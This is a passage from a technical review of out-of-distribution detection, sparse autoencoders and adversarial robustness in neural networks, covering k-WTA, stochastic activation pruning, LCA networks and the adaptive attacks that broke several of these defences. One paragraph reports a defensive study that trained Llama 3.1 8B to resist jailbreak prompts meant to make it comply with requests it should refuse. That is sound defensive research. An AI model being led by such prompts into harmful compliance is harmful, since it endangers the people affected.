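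The last case is feature collapse, which no threshold can correct. Clipping, pruning or scaling the penultimate activations **a** cannot help either, because if both images have the same **a**, they also have the same g(**a**).

A score can be useful without directly measuring the right quantity. For example, the energy score is not the probability that an image is familiar, but it ranks most far-OOD images below familiar ones. This argument assumes that the test images resemble those the system will meet, which the ranking reversals make doubtful.

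Another response is to give the detector names for other things an image might show. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this with models that compare images and text. They added other names to the 1,000 ImageNet names and measured what share of an image's total similarity fell on the ImageNet names, rather than measuring confidence among those names alone. For SigLIP2-g, one of these models, the best score without extra names had an FPR95 of 71.8% on the new ImageNet set. Adding about 20 similar classes for each ImageNet class, generated by a language model, reduced it to 51.3%. Adding the true names of the unfamiliar objects reduced it to 6.0%.

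The last result is not achievable in practice because it requires knowing the unfamiliar classes beforehand, but it shows that the model's features distinguished most of these objects. The detector failed mainly because it had nothing suitable to compare the objects with, and suppressing activations would not solve that problem.

Researchers also disagree about which inputs a detector should reject. Zhang and colleagues want it to accept a blurred photo of a dog, because "dog" is still one of the network's labels. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi want it to flag inputs from known classes if they have changed in a way that could make the network unreliable. One way to decide each case is Chow's rule, which accepts an input if the network is likely enough to label it correctly and rejects it otherwise.

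### What a gate could add to a rejection rule

A rejection rule, such as a confidence threshold, can only withhold a prediction, whereas a gate can change it. Suppose an image of a dog produces the activations (2, 2, 9), where fog has made the third unit abnormally active. The dog logit is the sum of the first two activations and the truck logit equals the third, so the network classifies the image as a truck by 9 to 4. A gate that caps each activation at 3 reduces the truck logit to 3, and the network classifies the image as a dog by 4 to 3.

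The same ceiling could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. ReAct, for example, slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images when the clipped network classified them. A useful gate would have to correct more answers on changed images than it makes wrong on familiar ones.

A gate can also act on part of a network. If one layer feeds several later components, for example, a gate could limit a few abnormal units while the rest continue to work. A threshold on the final score would not change what earlier layers pass on. This difference could matter in systems that act on intermediate features or produce a continuous output, such as a steering angle, instead of a class.

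The standard detection metrics do not measure either benefit. In the OpenOOD table, all methods have the same in-distribution accuracy because the original network supplies the labels. The full-spectrum benchmarks measure whether the detector accepts changed images of known classes, not whether a gate helps the network label them correctly.

A direct test would give a gated and an ungated network the same mixture of familiar, changed and OOD images, have each reject the same number, and count the correct and incorrect answers among the images each accepted. If the gated network gave more correct answers and no more incorrect ones, the gate would have improved the results in a way that a better threshold on the ungated network could not. None of the benchmark comparisons above includes this test.

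## Experiments with sparse codes learned from a large model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. Researchers mostly use SAEs to interpret models, but several studies from 2026 use them to detect or study out-of-distribution inputs. On a vision transformer, scores based on SAEs separate familiar from unfamiliar images much better than the energy score does, and about as well as a Mahalanobis distance on the original activations. Most of these studies only examine the sparse code and don't change how the model responds to an unfamiliar input.

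### How a top-k sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the activations **x** from one layer of a frozen network and computes how strongly each learned feature is present. In a top-k SAE, the k largest values survive and the rest become zero, as in a k-WTA layer. The decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the surviving features, each weighted by its strength. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, write the two steps as

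**h** = ReLU(top-k(W_enc(**x** − **b**) + **b**_enc))

**x̂** = W_dec **h** + **b**

where **h** is the sparse code, each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and **b** and **b**_enc are learned constants. For ViT-B/16, their SAE turns 768 activations into 6,144 possible features, of which at most 32 are active for any image.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average squared reconstruction error, ‖**x** − **x̂**‖², on ID data, without using class labels. Some features may never rank among the top k and so never get trained, so designers often add a second loss that trains these "dead" features to help reconstruct what the active ones miss. Another kind of SAE replaces the fixed k with a penalty in the training loss on the total strength of the code, which lets the number of active features vary between inputs.

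Suppose a network for cats and dogs has three activations, and its SAE has a cat feature with direction (1, 0, 0) and a dog feature with direction (0, 1, 0). The third activation is always zero for cats and dogs, so the SAE has no feature for it. With k = 1, a cat and a truck might give these results:

| Image | Activations | Code (cat, dog) | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
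| Cat | (4, 1, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Truck | (2, 1, 5) | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 26 |

The truck has a much larger reconstruction error and a weaker code, but the same feature is active for both images. A detector based only on which features are active would therefore miss the truck.

### Comparing an image's code with the class average

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained separate SAEs on several layers of a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet-1K. For the ViT, each SAE had 2,048 features and kept 128 or 384 of them, depending on the layer. Their detector, SAID, stores each class's average code at each layer. For a new image, it computes the cosine between the image's code and the average code of its predicted class at each layer, then averages these cosines over the layers.

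Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, used a single SAE on the ViT's class token, with 7,680 features and 128 active at a time. For each class, they selected the 15% of features with the highest average activation. Their score, Energy Profile Divergence (EPD), compares how an image divides its activation among these features with how the class average does:

EPD = Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

Pᵢ is feature i's share of the image's total activation over the selected features, and Qᵢ is its share in the class average. A higher EPD means a less familiar image. If the class averages are (8, 4, 2, 2), an image with activations (4, 2, 1, 1) has an EPD of zero because its shares are identical, even though its activations are half as large. An image with activations (2, 2, 2, 2) has an EPD of 0.17.

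Cosine similarity also ignores the overall strength of the code, but Oh and colleagues found that unfamiliar images activated the main features of their predicted class less strongly than familiar images did. Unfamiliar images barely activated the main features of other classes. Their activation was also spread more evenly among the predicted class's features, and EPD measures this difference in evenness.

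Karmacharya and colleagues got their best overall results by comparing codes with cosine similarity, but when Oh and colleagues used it in place of EPD, average AUROC fell from 87.3% to 81.4%. The two groups used different layers and different SAEs, so the best measure may depend on how the code was learned.

### A subspace signal for near-OOD images

Shin and Kim point out that codes vary greatly between images of the same class. In their SAE for ViT-B/16, the overlap between the sets of features active for two such images averaged only 0.09. With 32 active features per image, that means about five in common.

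They therefore use the SAE only to choose directions. For each class, their method, PLUS, takes the 16 features with the highest average activation and uses the subspace spanned by those features' decoder directions. It scales the network's activations to unit length, projects them onto the predicted class's subspace, and computes a squared Mahalanobis distance, z, in that subspace using the class's mean and covariance.

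PLUS standardises z and an existing detector's score on correctly classified ID images, then adds half of z to the detector's score. Higher values mean that an image is less familiar. Suppose a near-OOD image is only 0.2 standard deviations above the ID average on the existing detector but 3 above on z. Adding z raises its score from 0.2 to 0.2 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.7. For a texture with a detector score of 3 and a z of −1, adding z lowers the score to 2.5, which makes the texture harder to detect.

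### Results on ImageNet

The table gives AUROC in per cent (near-OOD / far-OOD) for the five OpenOOD v1.5 collections used with ImageNet-1K. The figures come from three papers, but they are reasonably comparable because the papers' results for the energy score on the same networks are almost identical.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 62.4 / 79.0 | 75.9 / 89.5 |
| ReAct | 69.3 / 85.7 | 77.4 / 93.7 |
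| ASH | 53.2 / 51.6 | 78.2 / 95.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 80.0 / 92.6 | 76.7 / 86.2 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9 / 93.3 | 74.7 / 95.1 |
| SAID | 80.0 / 94.9 | 71.4 / 92.4 |
| EPD | 79.0 / 92.8 | – |
| Energy with PLUS | 73.3 / 85.9 | 80.7 / 93.0 |
| ASH with PLUS | 70.5 / 72.2 | 81.3 / 95.6 |
| Mahalanobis++ with PLUS | 81.1 / 92.3 | 78.2 / 95.5 |

SAID has the best far-OOD result on ViT-B/16, mainly because of Textures, where it reaches 95.3% compared with 89.3% for the relative Mahalanobis distance. The two methods tie on near-OOD images. On ResNet-50, SAID is worse than the plain energy score on near-OOD images and worse than ReAct and ASH on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

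Karmacharya and colleagues report that SAID averages 89.6% with ResNet-50, against 87.1% for the energy score. Their average is more favourable to SAID because it includes MNIST, FashionMNIST and a set of COVID-19 medical images, which are all very unlike ImageNet photographs. Over the five OpenOOD collections alone, both methods average 84.0%.

Sparsity may not be the main reason for SAID's success. Using several layers instead of only the last improved its AUROC on every dataset, but a nearest-neighbour score on the original activations gained more from the extra layers. Detection was also worst with the sparsest codes and improved as the number of active features increased, up to about 448.

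The early layers also make SAID sensitive to corruption. Blurred and noisy versions of ImageNet photographs largely overlap with clean ones in the ViT's final layer, but some earlier layers separate them. Karmacharya and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to flag corrupted images as OOD. This sensitivity could lower SAID's score on a full-spectrum benchmark, which counts corrupted images as in-distribution.

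In Oh and colleagues' main comparison on ViT-B/16, EPD had the lowest average FPR95, at 41.0%, compared with 43.4% for the relative Mahalanobis distance. But that comparison left out Mahalanobis++, which they tested separately. Averaging its results over the five collections gives an FPR95 of 39.5% and an AUROC of 88.7%, both better than EPD's 41.0% and 87.3%. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, EPD had an AUROC of 87.2%, between the energy score (86.4%) and ReAct (87.9%).

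Both papers define FPR95 as the share of OOD images accepted, but their figures seem to follow OpenOOD's reversed definition, the share of familiar images rejected. For the energy score on ResNet-50, Karmacharya and colleagues' values average 50.5% over the five OpenOOD collections, which matches Guglielmo and Masana's result under the reversed definition. Oh and colleagues' values for the energy score on ViT-B/16 match those of Karmacharya and colleagues, so both papers probably use that definition.

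### How much the SAE adds to PLUS

Shin and Kim added PLUS to 18 detectors on seven networks, and near-OOD AUROC rose in all 126 combinations. Far-OOD AUROC rose in 321 of 378 comparisons and never fell by more than about 1.8 points. Detectors that had worked badly improved the most. On ViT-B/16, for example, PLUS raised the energy score's near-OOD AUROC by 10.9 points, but it was still well below that of Mahalanobis++ without PLUS.

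For Mahalanobis++ on the same network, PLUS raised near-OOD AUROC by 1.2 points and lowered far-OOD AUROC by 1.0. The average over all five collections went from 87.9% to 87.8%. The near-OOD gain is no larger than the difference between two implementations of Mahalanobis++. Oh and colleagues measured a near-OOD AUROC of 81.3% without PLUS, higher than the 81.1% Shin and Kim measured with it.

Combining any two detectors can improve results, so Shin and Kim also added z to 714 combinations of two existing detectors. Near-OOD AUROC rose every time, which suggests that z contains information the existing scores lack.

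Principal component analysis can also provide that information. Shin and Kim replaced the SAE directions with each class's top 16 principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. Average near-OOD AUROC over the seven networks was 79.7% with either set of directions. The SAE directions were better on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and the principal components were better on the other five. Random directions gave essentially no improvement.

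### Following a language model into unfamiliar text

It is hard to know what counts as out-of-distribution for a language model trained on much of the internet. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small, 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 only on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain no typing errors, so misspelled words are unfamiliar to the model. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo could not change how a word was divided into tokens.

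One experiment used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that did not fix the number of active features. As more words were misspelled, the number of different features active over a story rose almost steadily. In the sixth of the model's eight layers, it was nearly 30% higher with a typo in every word than for clean text. The unfamiliar input thus produced a broader response, much as a new stimulus does in many recordings of cortex.

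Suresh and colleagues combined this effect with reconstruction error in a single score:

score = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² / s + Σᵢ hᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here, s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, hᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples in which that feature is active. A feature with a strength of 2 adds 9.2 to the score if it is active in 1% of training examples, 0 if active in 50%, and −4.4 if active in 90%. The result is called an energy score, although it does not use logits. A higher value means less familiar text.

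The average score was 527.9 for clean text and 568.7 for the same text with half the words misspelled. When 20% of words had typos, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text, so the score may detect light misspelling less reliably than heavy.

In Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, typos also increased the number of active features. When 5% of the words in each question had typos, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped from 66.7% to 51.0%. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the extra features distract the model. However, unlike a character-level model, Llama often splits a misspelled word into more tokens, and more tokens can activate more features even if none of them is unusual.

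### Unstable and missing features

Earlier work found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points can learn different features, as both Suresh and colleagues and Shin and Kim acknowledge. A detector that relies on particular features might therefore give different results if someone retrained the SAE.

Suresh and colleagues reply that the features together still span a consistent subspace, and that their own measures were stable across random starts. But a shared subspace does not guarantee the same sparse code. Suppose one SAE has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Both pairs span the whole plane. The activations (3, 1) have the codes (3, 1) in the first SAE and (2.6, 1.8) in the second, and both codes reconstruct them exactly. But if each SAE keeps only its stronger feature, the squared errors are 1 and 3.24, respectively.

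Testing whether a score is stable requires training several SAEs. In their main comparisons, Karmacharya et al. and Oh et al. report one value per method without showing how much it varies between training runs, so leads of a point or two are hard to interpret.

An SAE trained only on familiar inputs may also lack features for new content. In the earlier example, the SAE represents the truck as a weak cat because it has no feature for the truck's strongest activation. SAID and EPD could both miss such an image because they use only the code, not the reconstruction error. A larger set of features would not necessarily help if the training data did not lead the SAE to represent the new content.

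### Changing the response as well as reading it

An SAE could also act as a gate if the network's later layers received its reconstruction instead of the original activations. In the truck example, they would receive (2, 0, 0) instead of (2, 1, 5). This removes the unfamiliar part of the response, but the rest looks like a cat, so the system would still need the reconstruction error to reject the image. The cat's activations would also change, from (4, 1, 0) to (4, 0, 0), which could reduce accuracy on familiar images. SAID, EPD and PLUS leave the network's activations unchanged, so their results do not measure either effect.

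Suresh and colleagues changed the model's response through further training. They added small trainable components to the layers of Llama 3.1 8B before layer 19. Training then moved the SAE code at layer 19 for unfamiliar inputs towards the average code for familiar ones. Unlike a gate, this method changes the weights used for every input and needs examples of the unfamiliar inputs in advance.

One experiment used questions about passages that speech-recognition software had transcribed with errors. Before training, the model gave exactly the right answer to 49.5% of questions about these passages and 60.0% of questions about the clean originals. After training on 5,000 pairs of passages, it did so for 58.3% and 67.9%. The gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.6 points, so most of the improvement was not specific to unfamiliar text.

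They also trained the model on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make it comply with requests it should refuse. Here, the target was the average code for jailbreak attempts the model had refused. On 1,988 prompts not used in training, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%. Accuracy on MMLU fell by only 0.09 points, and the share of harmless requests the model refused fell from 3.5% to 3.0%. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the result does not show how well the model would resist new kinds of jailbreak.

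## Attack tests of sparse and competitive networks

Image classifiers with either of two sparse gates, k-winners-take-all and stochastic activation pruning, lost nearly all their accuracy when researchers attacked them with methods designed for those gates. The gates had seemed to protect against adversarial examples, but they had only made such examples harder to find. Networks with lateral inhibition have stronger theoretical support, including a proof for one simple model, but the experiments on them used standard attacks rather than attacks designed for lateral inhibition.

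Most of these tests measure whether a network still labels an image of a known class correctly after an attacker alters it. An attacker can also alter an unfamiliar image until an OOD detector classifies it as in-distribution.

### Why a sparse network might resist small changes

An adversarial change can be tiny in every pixel and still have a large total effect. Suppose a logit depends on 1,000 active units, each with a weight of 0.1, and an attacker can shift each unit by 0.02. The attacker can then shift the logit by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 2. If a gate leaves only 100 units active, the largest shift through those units is 0.2.

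This argument is incomplete because the gate also removes much of the useful signal, so a shift of 0.2 may now matter as much as a shift of 2 did before. The calculation also assumes that the same units stay active, but a small change to the input can make other units win.

In most of the image tests below, the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the range from black to white, or about 3%. Robust accuracy is the share of images the network labels correctly under attack.

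### k-winners-take-all and its jumps

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) replaced every ReLU in a network with a k-WTA gate. The gate keeps a fixed share γ of each layer's outputs, so a layer of 1,000 units with γ = 0.1 keeps the 100 largest. They aimed to make adversarial examples hard to find rather than eliminate them.

Attackers usually search with the gradient, which measures how the network's loss responds to a tiny change in each pixel. A k-WTA gate makes the output jump whenever one winner replaces another. Suppose a layer keeps only its strongest unit, and two units have activations of 2.00 and 1.99. Their weights in the "dog" logit are 3 and −3, so the logit is 6.00. If a small change lowers the first activation to 1.98, the second unit wins and the logit becomes −5.97. The gradient before the jump depends only on the first unit,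 so an attacker can't use it to predict the jump.

Xiao and colleagues proved that such changes of winner are common in wide layers with random initial weights and no constants. If the layer has m inputs and an attacker moves the input sideways by a share √β of its length, the winners almost certainly change once the number of units exceeds a constant times

n log n, where n = m / (γβ)

With 100 inputs, γ = 0.1 and a sideways change of 10%, β is 0.01 and n is 100,000. The required width is about 1.15 million units times a constant that the theorem does not specify. The proof therefore explains why wider layers jump more often, but it gives little information about a particular trained network. Xiao and colleagues did see frequent jumps in a trained ResNet-18.

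Scaling an input up or down does not change which units win in this setting, so top-k selection does not limit confidence far from the training data.

Training also follows gradients, but Xiao and colleagues explain that the jumps don't disrupt it much because different training images tend to activate different sets of winners. A small update to the weights changes only a few of these sets, so the loss summed over all the images changes fairly smoothly.

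In their tests, k-WTA with γ = 0.1 had higher robust accuracy than ReLU on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with all four training methods. Its accuracy on clean images was usually a few points lower. Smaller values of γ reduced both kinds of accuracy.

### Pruning activations at random

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) makes the gate random, so an attacker can't know which units will be active. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treated attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which the best strategy is generally random.

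SAP gives each activation hⱼ in a layer a probability proportional to its size, then makes r random draws, returning each unit to the pool after it is drawn. A unit survives if at least one draw picks it:

pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|

qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ

Here qⱼ is the probability that unit j survives. SAP sets the units that don't survive to zero and divides each surviving activation by its qⱼ. The results for activations of (6, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5) and five draws are as follows.

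| Activation | Chance of survival | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.99 | 6.06 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.97 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 2.21 |

Dividing by qⱼ keeps each unit's average activation unchanged, so SAP doesn't weaken the layer's average response to any input, familiar or unfamiliar. Dhillon and colleagues could add SAP to pretrained networks without further training.

Their main tests used an attack that takes a single step along the gradient, averaged over several random draws. An unprotected ResNet-20 classified 89.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 56.4% after the attack changed each pixel by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

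They also combined SAP with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. SAP reduced the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 75.0% to 74.1%, but raised its accuracy under attack by 7.8 points for changes of up to 16 and 7.9 points for changes of up to 32. Ordinary dropout gave no comparable protection.

### What attacks designed for these gates found

An adaptive evaluation attacks a defence using knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences published at leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Nearly all the original papers had included an adaptive test, but those tests were too weak.

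The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent for k-WTA networks with γ = 0.1 and for ReLU networks. The first two columns of results come from Xiao and colleagues, and the last comes from Tramèr and colleagues, who did not retest the ReLU networks.

| Gate and training | Clean images | Original attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary | 92.9 | 0.0 | – |
| k-WTA, ordinary | 89.3 | 13.1 | 0.0 |
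| ReLU, adversarial | 83.5 | 43.6 | – |
| k-WTA, adversarial | 78.9 | 50.7 | 0.16 |

Tramèr and colleagues plotted how a k-WTA network's output changes as an image moves in a random direction. Even when the image changed by less than 0.1%, the output stayed on one plateau and then jumped to another, so the gradient describes only the current plateau.

A staircase can have the same property if it descends to the right but each step tilts slightly upward to the right. Someone who measures the slope of a single step will conclude that the staircase rises to the right, but comparing points several steps apart shows that it falls. The adaptive attack succeeded because it measured the average trend over a wider area around the image.

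Xiao and colleagues also tried adversarial images made for a different network, which don't depend on the k-WTA network's gradient. The ordinarily trained k-WTA network classified 62.6% of these correctly, so they seemed less effective than direct attacks. But Tramèr and colleagues point out that such images often fail because the two networks differ internally, so this test could not rule out a hidden gradient.

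Adding k-WTA to adversarial training seems to have removed nearly all the protection that such training normally provides. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked an adversarially trained network without k-WTA, and it still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Adversarial training can only teach a network to correct errors that the training attack finds, so if a gate hides most errors from that attack, the network never learns to correct them. Athalye and colleagues saw a similar effect with a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of on-off values. The defence had a claimed robust accuracy of 80% when combined with adversarial training, but their attack reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone reached about 50%.

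### The corrected test of SAP

Athalye and colleagues also reported that their attack reduced SAP's accuracy to 0%. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) later reported a mistake in that test. SAP should average its output over many random passes, but the re-implementation used only one. To keep clean accuracy at about 83%, it also made twice as many draws as the original paper recommended, which left more units active and weakened the defence.

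The original attack usually failed against the correct version of SAP. But 70% of the adversarial images that Dhillon and Carlini made for the same network without SAP still produced the intended wrong label after SAP was switched on. Random pruning had left many of the network's errors in place, and a revised attack that used this reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%.

Dhillon helped design SAP and Carlini helped write the original attack, so their joint result is stronger evidence than either earlier paper.

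### Signs of a hidden gradient

Athalye and colleagues call a gradient "obfuscated" when a defence's design makes it useless for finding adversarial examples. Seven of the nine defences they studied relied on this effect. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three reasons a gradient may fail to guide an attack. The network's output may jump or have no useful slope, as with k-WTA. The network may make random choices, as SAP does. The gradient may also shrink to almost nothing, or grow out of control, as it passes through a very long calculation.

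Other gates could cause the same problems. A unit that outputs zero far from its stored example provides no gradient there, and neither does a unit whose activation ReAct has clipped at its upper limit. In Khanna and colleagues' stacked distance-based layers, gradients fade with depth. An ordinary attack on one of these networks could therefore fail only because it had no useful gradient to follow.

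Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs:

- An attack with one step does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the gradient does more damage than one that uses it.
- Random search finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- Accuracy hardly falls when the attacker may make larger changes.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

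A network can show none of these signs and still have a hidden gradient. One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but an attack may fail because it was a poor one. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test, not that the techniques they examined are worthless. The original experiments on Pavlitska and colleagues' expert layers did not include such a test.

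### Local competition between units

A local winner-take-all (LWTA) layer divides its units into small groups and keeps the strongest unit in each. If the groups are pairs, activations of (6, 2, 1, 0.5) become (6, 0, 1, 0), whereas k-WTA with k = 2 would give (6, 2, 0, 0). LWTA can keep a weak unit because it compares each unit only with the others in its group.

Researchers originally used LWTA to stop networks from forgetting old tasks when they learned new ones. Xiao and colleagues report that k-WTA was more robust than LWTA in their tests. That ranking is unreliable because their attacks made k-WTA look much more robust than it was.

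A stochastic version picks each group's winner at random, with stronger units more likely to win. It has both the jumps of k-WTA and the randomness of SAP, and either could make an ordinary gradient attack underestimate its errors. If such a network also uses adversarial training, a fair test needs to compare it with a network trained the same way but without the competition, because the training alone could account for all of the robustness.

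### Lateral inhibition in a sparse code

k-WTA compares only the sizes of activations. In sparse coding, units compete according to how much their patterns overlap. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, studied a network of this kind called the locally competitive algorithm (LCA). It represents an image **s** as a sum of learned patterns **Φ**ᵢ with activations aᵢ, and it seeks the activations that minimise

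½ ‖**s** − Σᵢ aᵢ**Φ**ᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed image, and the second penalises activity. A larger λ makes the code sparser. Each unit k has an internal state uₖ, similar to a neuron's voltage, which changes over time:

τ duₖ/dt = bₖ − Σₙ Gₖₙaₙ − uₖ, summed over the other units n

aₖ = max(0, uₖ − λ)

The drive bₖ = **Φ**ₖ·**s** measures how well the image matches the unit's pattern, and τ sets the speed of change. The inhibition Gₖₙ = **Φ**ₖ·**Φ**ₙ is stronger between units with similar patterns. A sparse autoencoder computes its code in one pass, while the LCA's units keep adjusting until they settle.

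Suppose two units have patterns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so G is 0.6, and let the threshold λ be 0.2. The image (1, 0) matches the first pattern exactly and gives drives of 1 and 0.6. The first unit settles at 0.8. It inhibits the second by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which leaves the second unit's state at 0.12, below the threshold, so it stays silent. The table also shows what happens when the image moves sideways to (1, 0.5).

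| Image | Units with inhibition | Units without inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8, 0 | 0.8, 0.4 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.8 |

Without inhibition, the first unit responds equally to both images, because the change is at right angles to its pattern. With inhibition, its response falls from 0.8 to 0.5, since the second unit now accounts for part of the image.

### Curved responses and their limits

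Paiton and colleagues describe this difference geometrically. For a unit without inhibition, all images that produce a given response lie on a flat surface. In the LCA, the surface usually curves away from the origin, because a unit responds less as the image moves sideways from its pattern.

The curvature also makes LCA units more selective. Paiton and colleagues tested LCA units and linear units with the same weights on 100,000 natural image patches. Fewer patches drove an LCA unit to at least half its maximum response than did so for a linear unit. This is a form of response limiting, but the test did not include OOD inputs.

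A gradient attack moves an image at right angles to the surface on which a unit's response is constant. To strengthen an LCA unit's response, it therefore has to move the image towards the unit's pattern, which makes the change more likely to be visible. In one example, an attack altered a handwritten 1 so that the network labelled it "3", and the altered image also looked somewhat like a 3.

Paiton and colleagues compared classifiers with an LCA first layer to classifiers with ordinary layers. The two types had the same number of trainable weights and similar accuracy and confidence calibration. Each attack altered an image until the network assigned a chosen wrong label a probability of 90%. In all but one comparison of two-layer networks, the LCA version required a larger change to the image. The benefit was smaller for greyscale CIFAR-10 images than for MNIST digits, and smaller still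 with deeper classifiers.

The size of the change an attack finds is only an upper limit on the smallest change that would work. The LCA computes its output through many repeated adjustments, which may make its gradient harder to follow, so an attack designed for the LCA might find smaller changes.

Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that their geometric argument does not directly predict the size of the required change. The two-unit example shows why, since competition between overlapping patterns can make a unit more sensitive to some small changes. Near the image (1, 0.5), the first unit's response changes fastest in the direction (1, −0.75), at a rate of 1.25 per unit of distance, compared with 1 without inhibition.

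### A certified limit for sparse codes

A proof can avoid the problem of weak attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) studied a sparse code followed by a linear classifier. Their code minimises nearly the same quantity as the LCA but also allows negative activations. They proved that no change of length ν or less can alter the predicted label if

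ν ≤ min( τₛ / 2, ρ √(1 − ηₛ) / c )

The quantities in this formula are:

- τₛ, the encoder gap, measures how far the patterns outside a set of s are from becoming active. (This τ is unrelated to the LCA's time constant.)
- ρ is the lead of the top class over the next one.
- ηₛ measures how much any s patterns overlap. It is 0 for patterns at right angles and must be below 1.
- c is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes.

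The encoder gap depends on the remainder, which is the part of the image that the code does not reconstruct. For the image (1, 0) in the two-unit example, the code is (0.8, 0) and the remainder is (0.2, 0). The silent pattern's match with this remainder is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. A pattern becomes active only when its match reaches λ = 0.2, so the gap for s = 1 is 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08.

If each unit has a weight of 1 for its own class, then ρ is 0.8, c is 1.41 and η₁ is 0. The two limits are 0.04 and 0.57, so the certified radius is 0.04. This guarantee is valid but very conservative, since the smallest change that alters the label in this example has a length of about 0.45.

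The overlap term reflects the same sensitivity as in the LCA. Under the theorem's conditions, a change of length ν in the image changes the code by at most ν / √(1 − ηₛ). If ηₛ is 0.6, the code changes by at most 1.58 times as much as the image.

Sulam and colleagues trained such a classifier with 256 patterns on MNIST. On 200 test digits, its share of predictions that were both correct and certified was comparable to that of randomised smoothing, a general method that adds noise to the input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. The classifier's guarantee is certain and takes little computation.

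The guarantee cannot cover large changes, because the encoder gap never exceeds λ and the certified radius is therefore at most λ/2. For inputs of length up to 1, the maximum radius is 0.10 with λ = 0.2 and 0.15 with λ = 0.3, the two values used. A larger λ raises this maximum but makes the code simpler, which can reduce accuracy. The radius limits the total length of the change, so it is not comparable with the limit of 8/255 per pixel.

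The proof covers one sparse layer and a linear classifier. Sulam and colleagues expect its overlap condition to become too strict for convolutional patterns, which are common in image networks. The certificate also applies in the same way to familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the network labels a truck "dog" and the conditions hold, small changes to the image cannot alter that wrong label.

### LCA layers for speech commands

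In *LCANets++*, Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023) used LCA layers to recognise the spoken words "yes", "no" and "stop". The earlier LCANets had an LCA only in the first layer. LCANets++ use it in several layers, with a normalisation layer between them to keep the codes from becoming too sparse.

The table gives accuracy in per cent when an attacker can change each sound feature by up to ε. FGSM makes the change in a single step, while PGD takes several.

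| Attack | Network | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.016 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Ordinary convolutional | 86.6 | 43.9 | 19.6 | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| FGSM | LCANet | 93.9 | 26.1 | 12.3 | 9.2 | 6.2 |
| FGSM | LCANet++ | 95.0 | 67.9 | 41.8 | 41.7 | 41.4 |
| PGD | Ordinary convolutional | 86.6 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| PGD | LCANet | 93.9 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PGD | LCANet++ | 95.0 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |

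LCANet++ looks much more robust than the other two networks, but its results show two of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. At ε = 0.03, its accuracy is 41.4% under the single-step attack but 56.7% under PGD, which takes several steps. Tripling the permitted change from 0.01 to 0.03 also barely lowers its accuracy under PGD. Both patterns suggest that PGD did not follow the gradient well, so the real robust accuracy may be much lower. Dibbo and colleagues do not report an attack designed for the LCA layers.

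A single LCA layer gave no protection against PGD. At ε = 0.01, the LCANet's accuracy was 2.8%, compared with 38.2% for the ordinary network.

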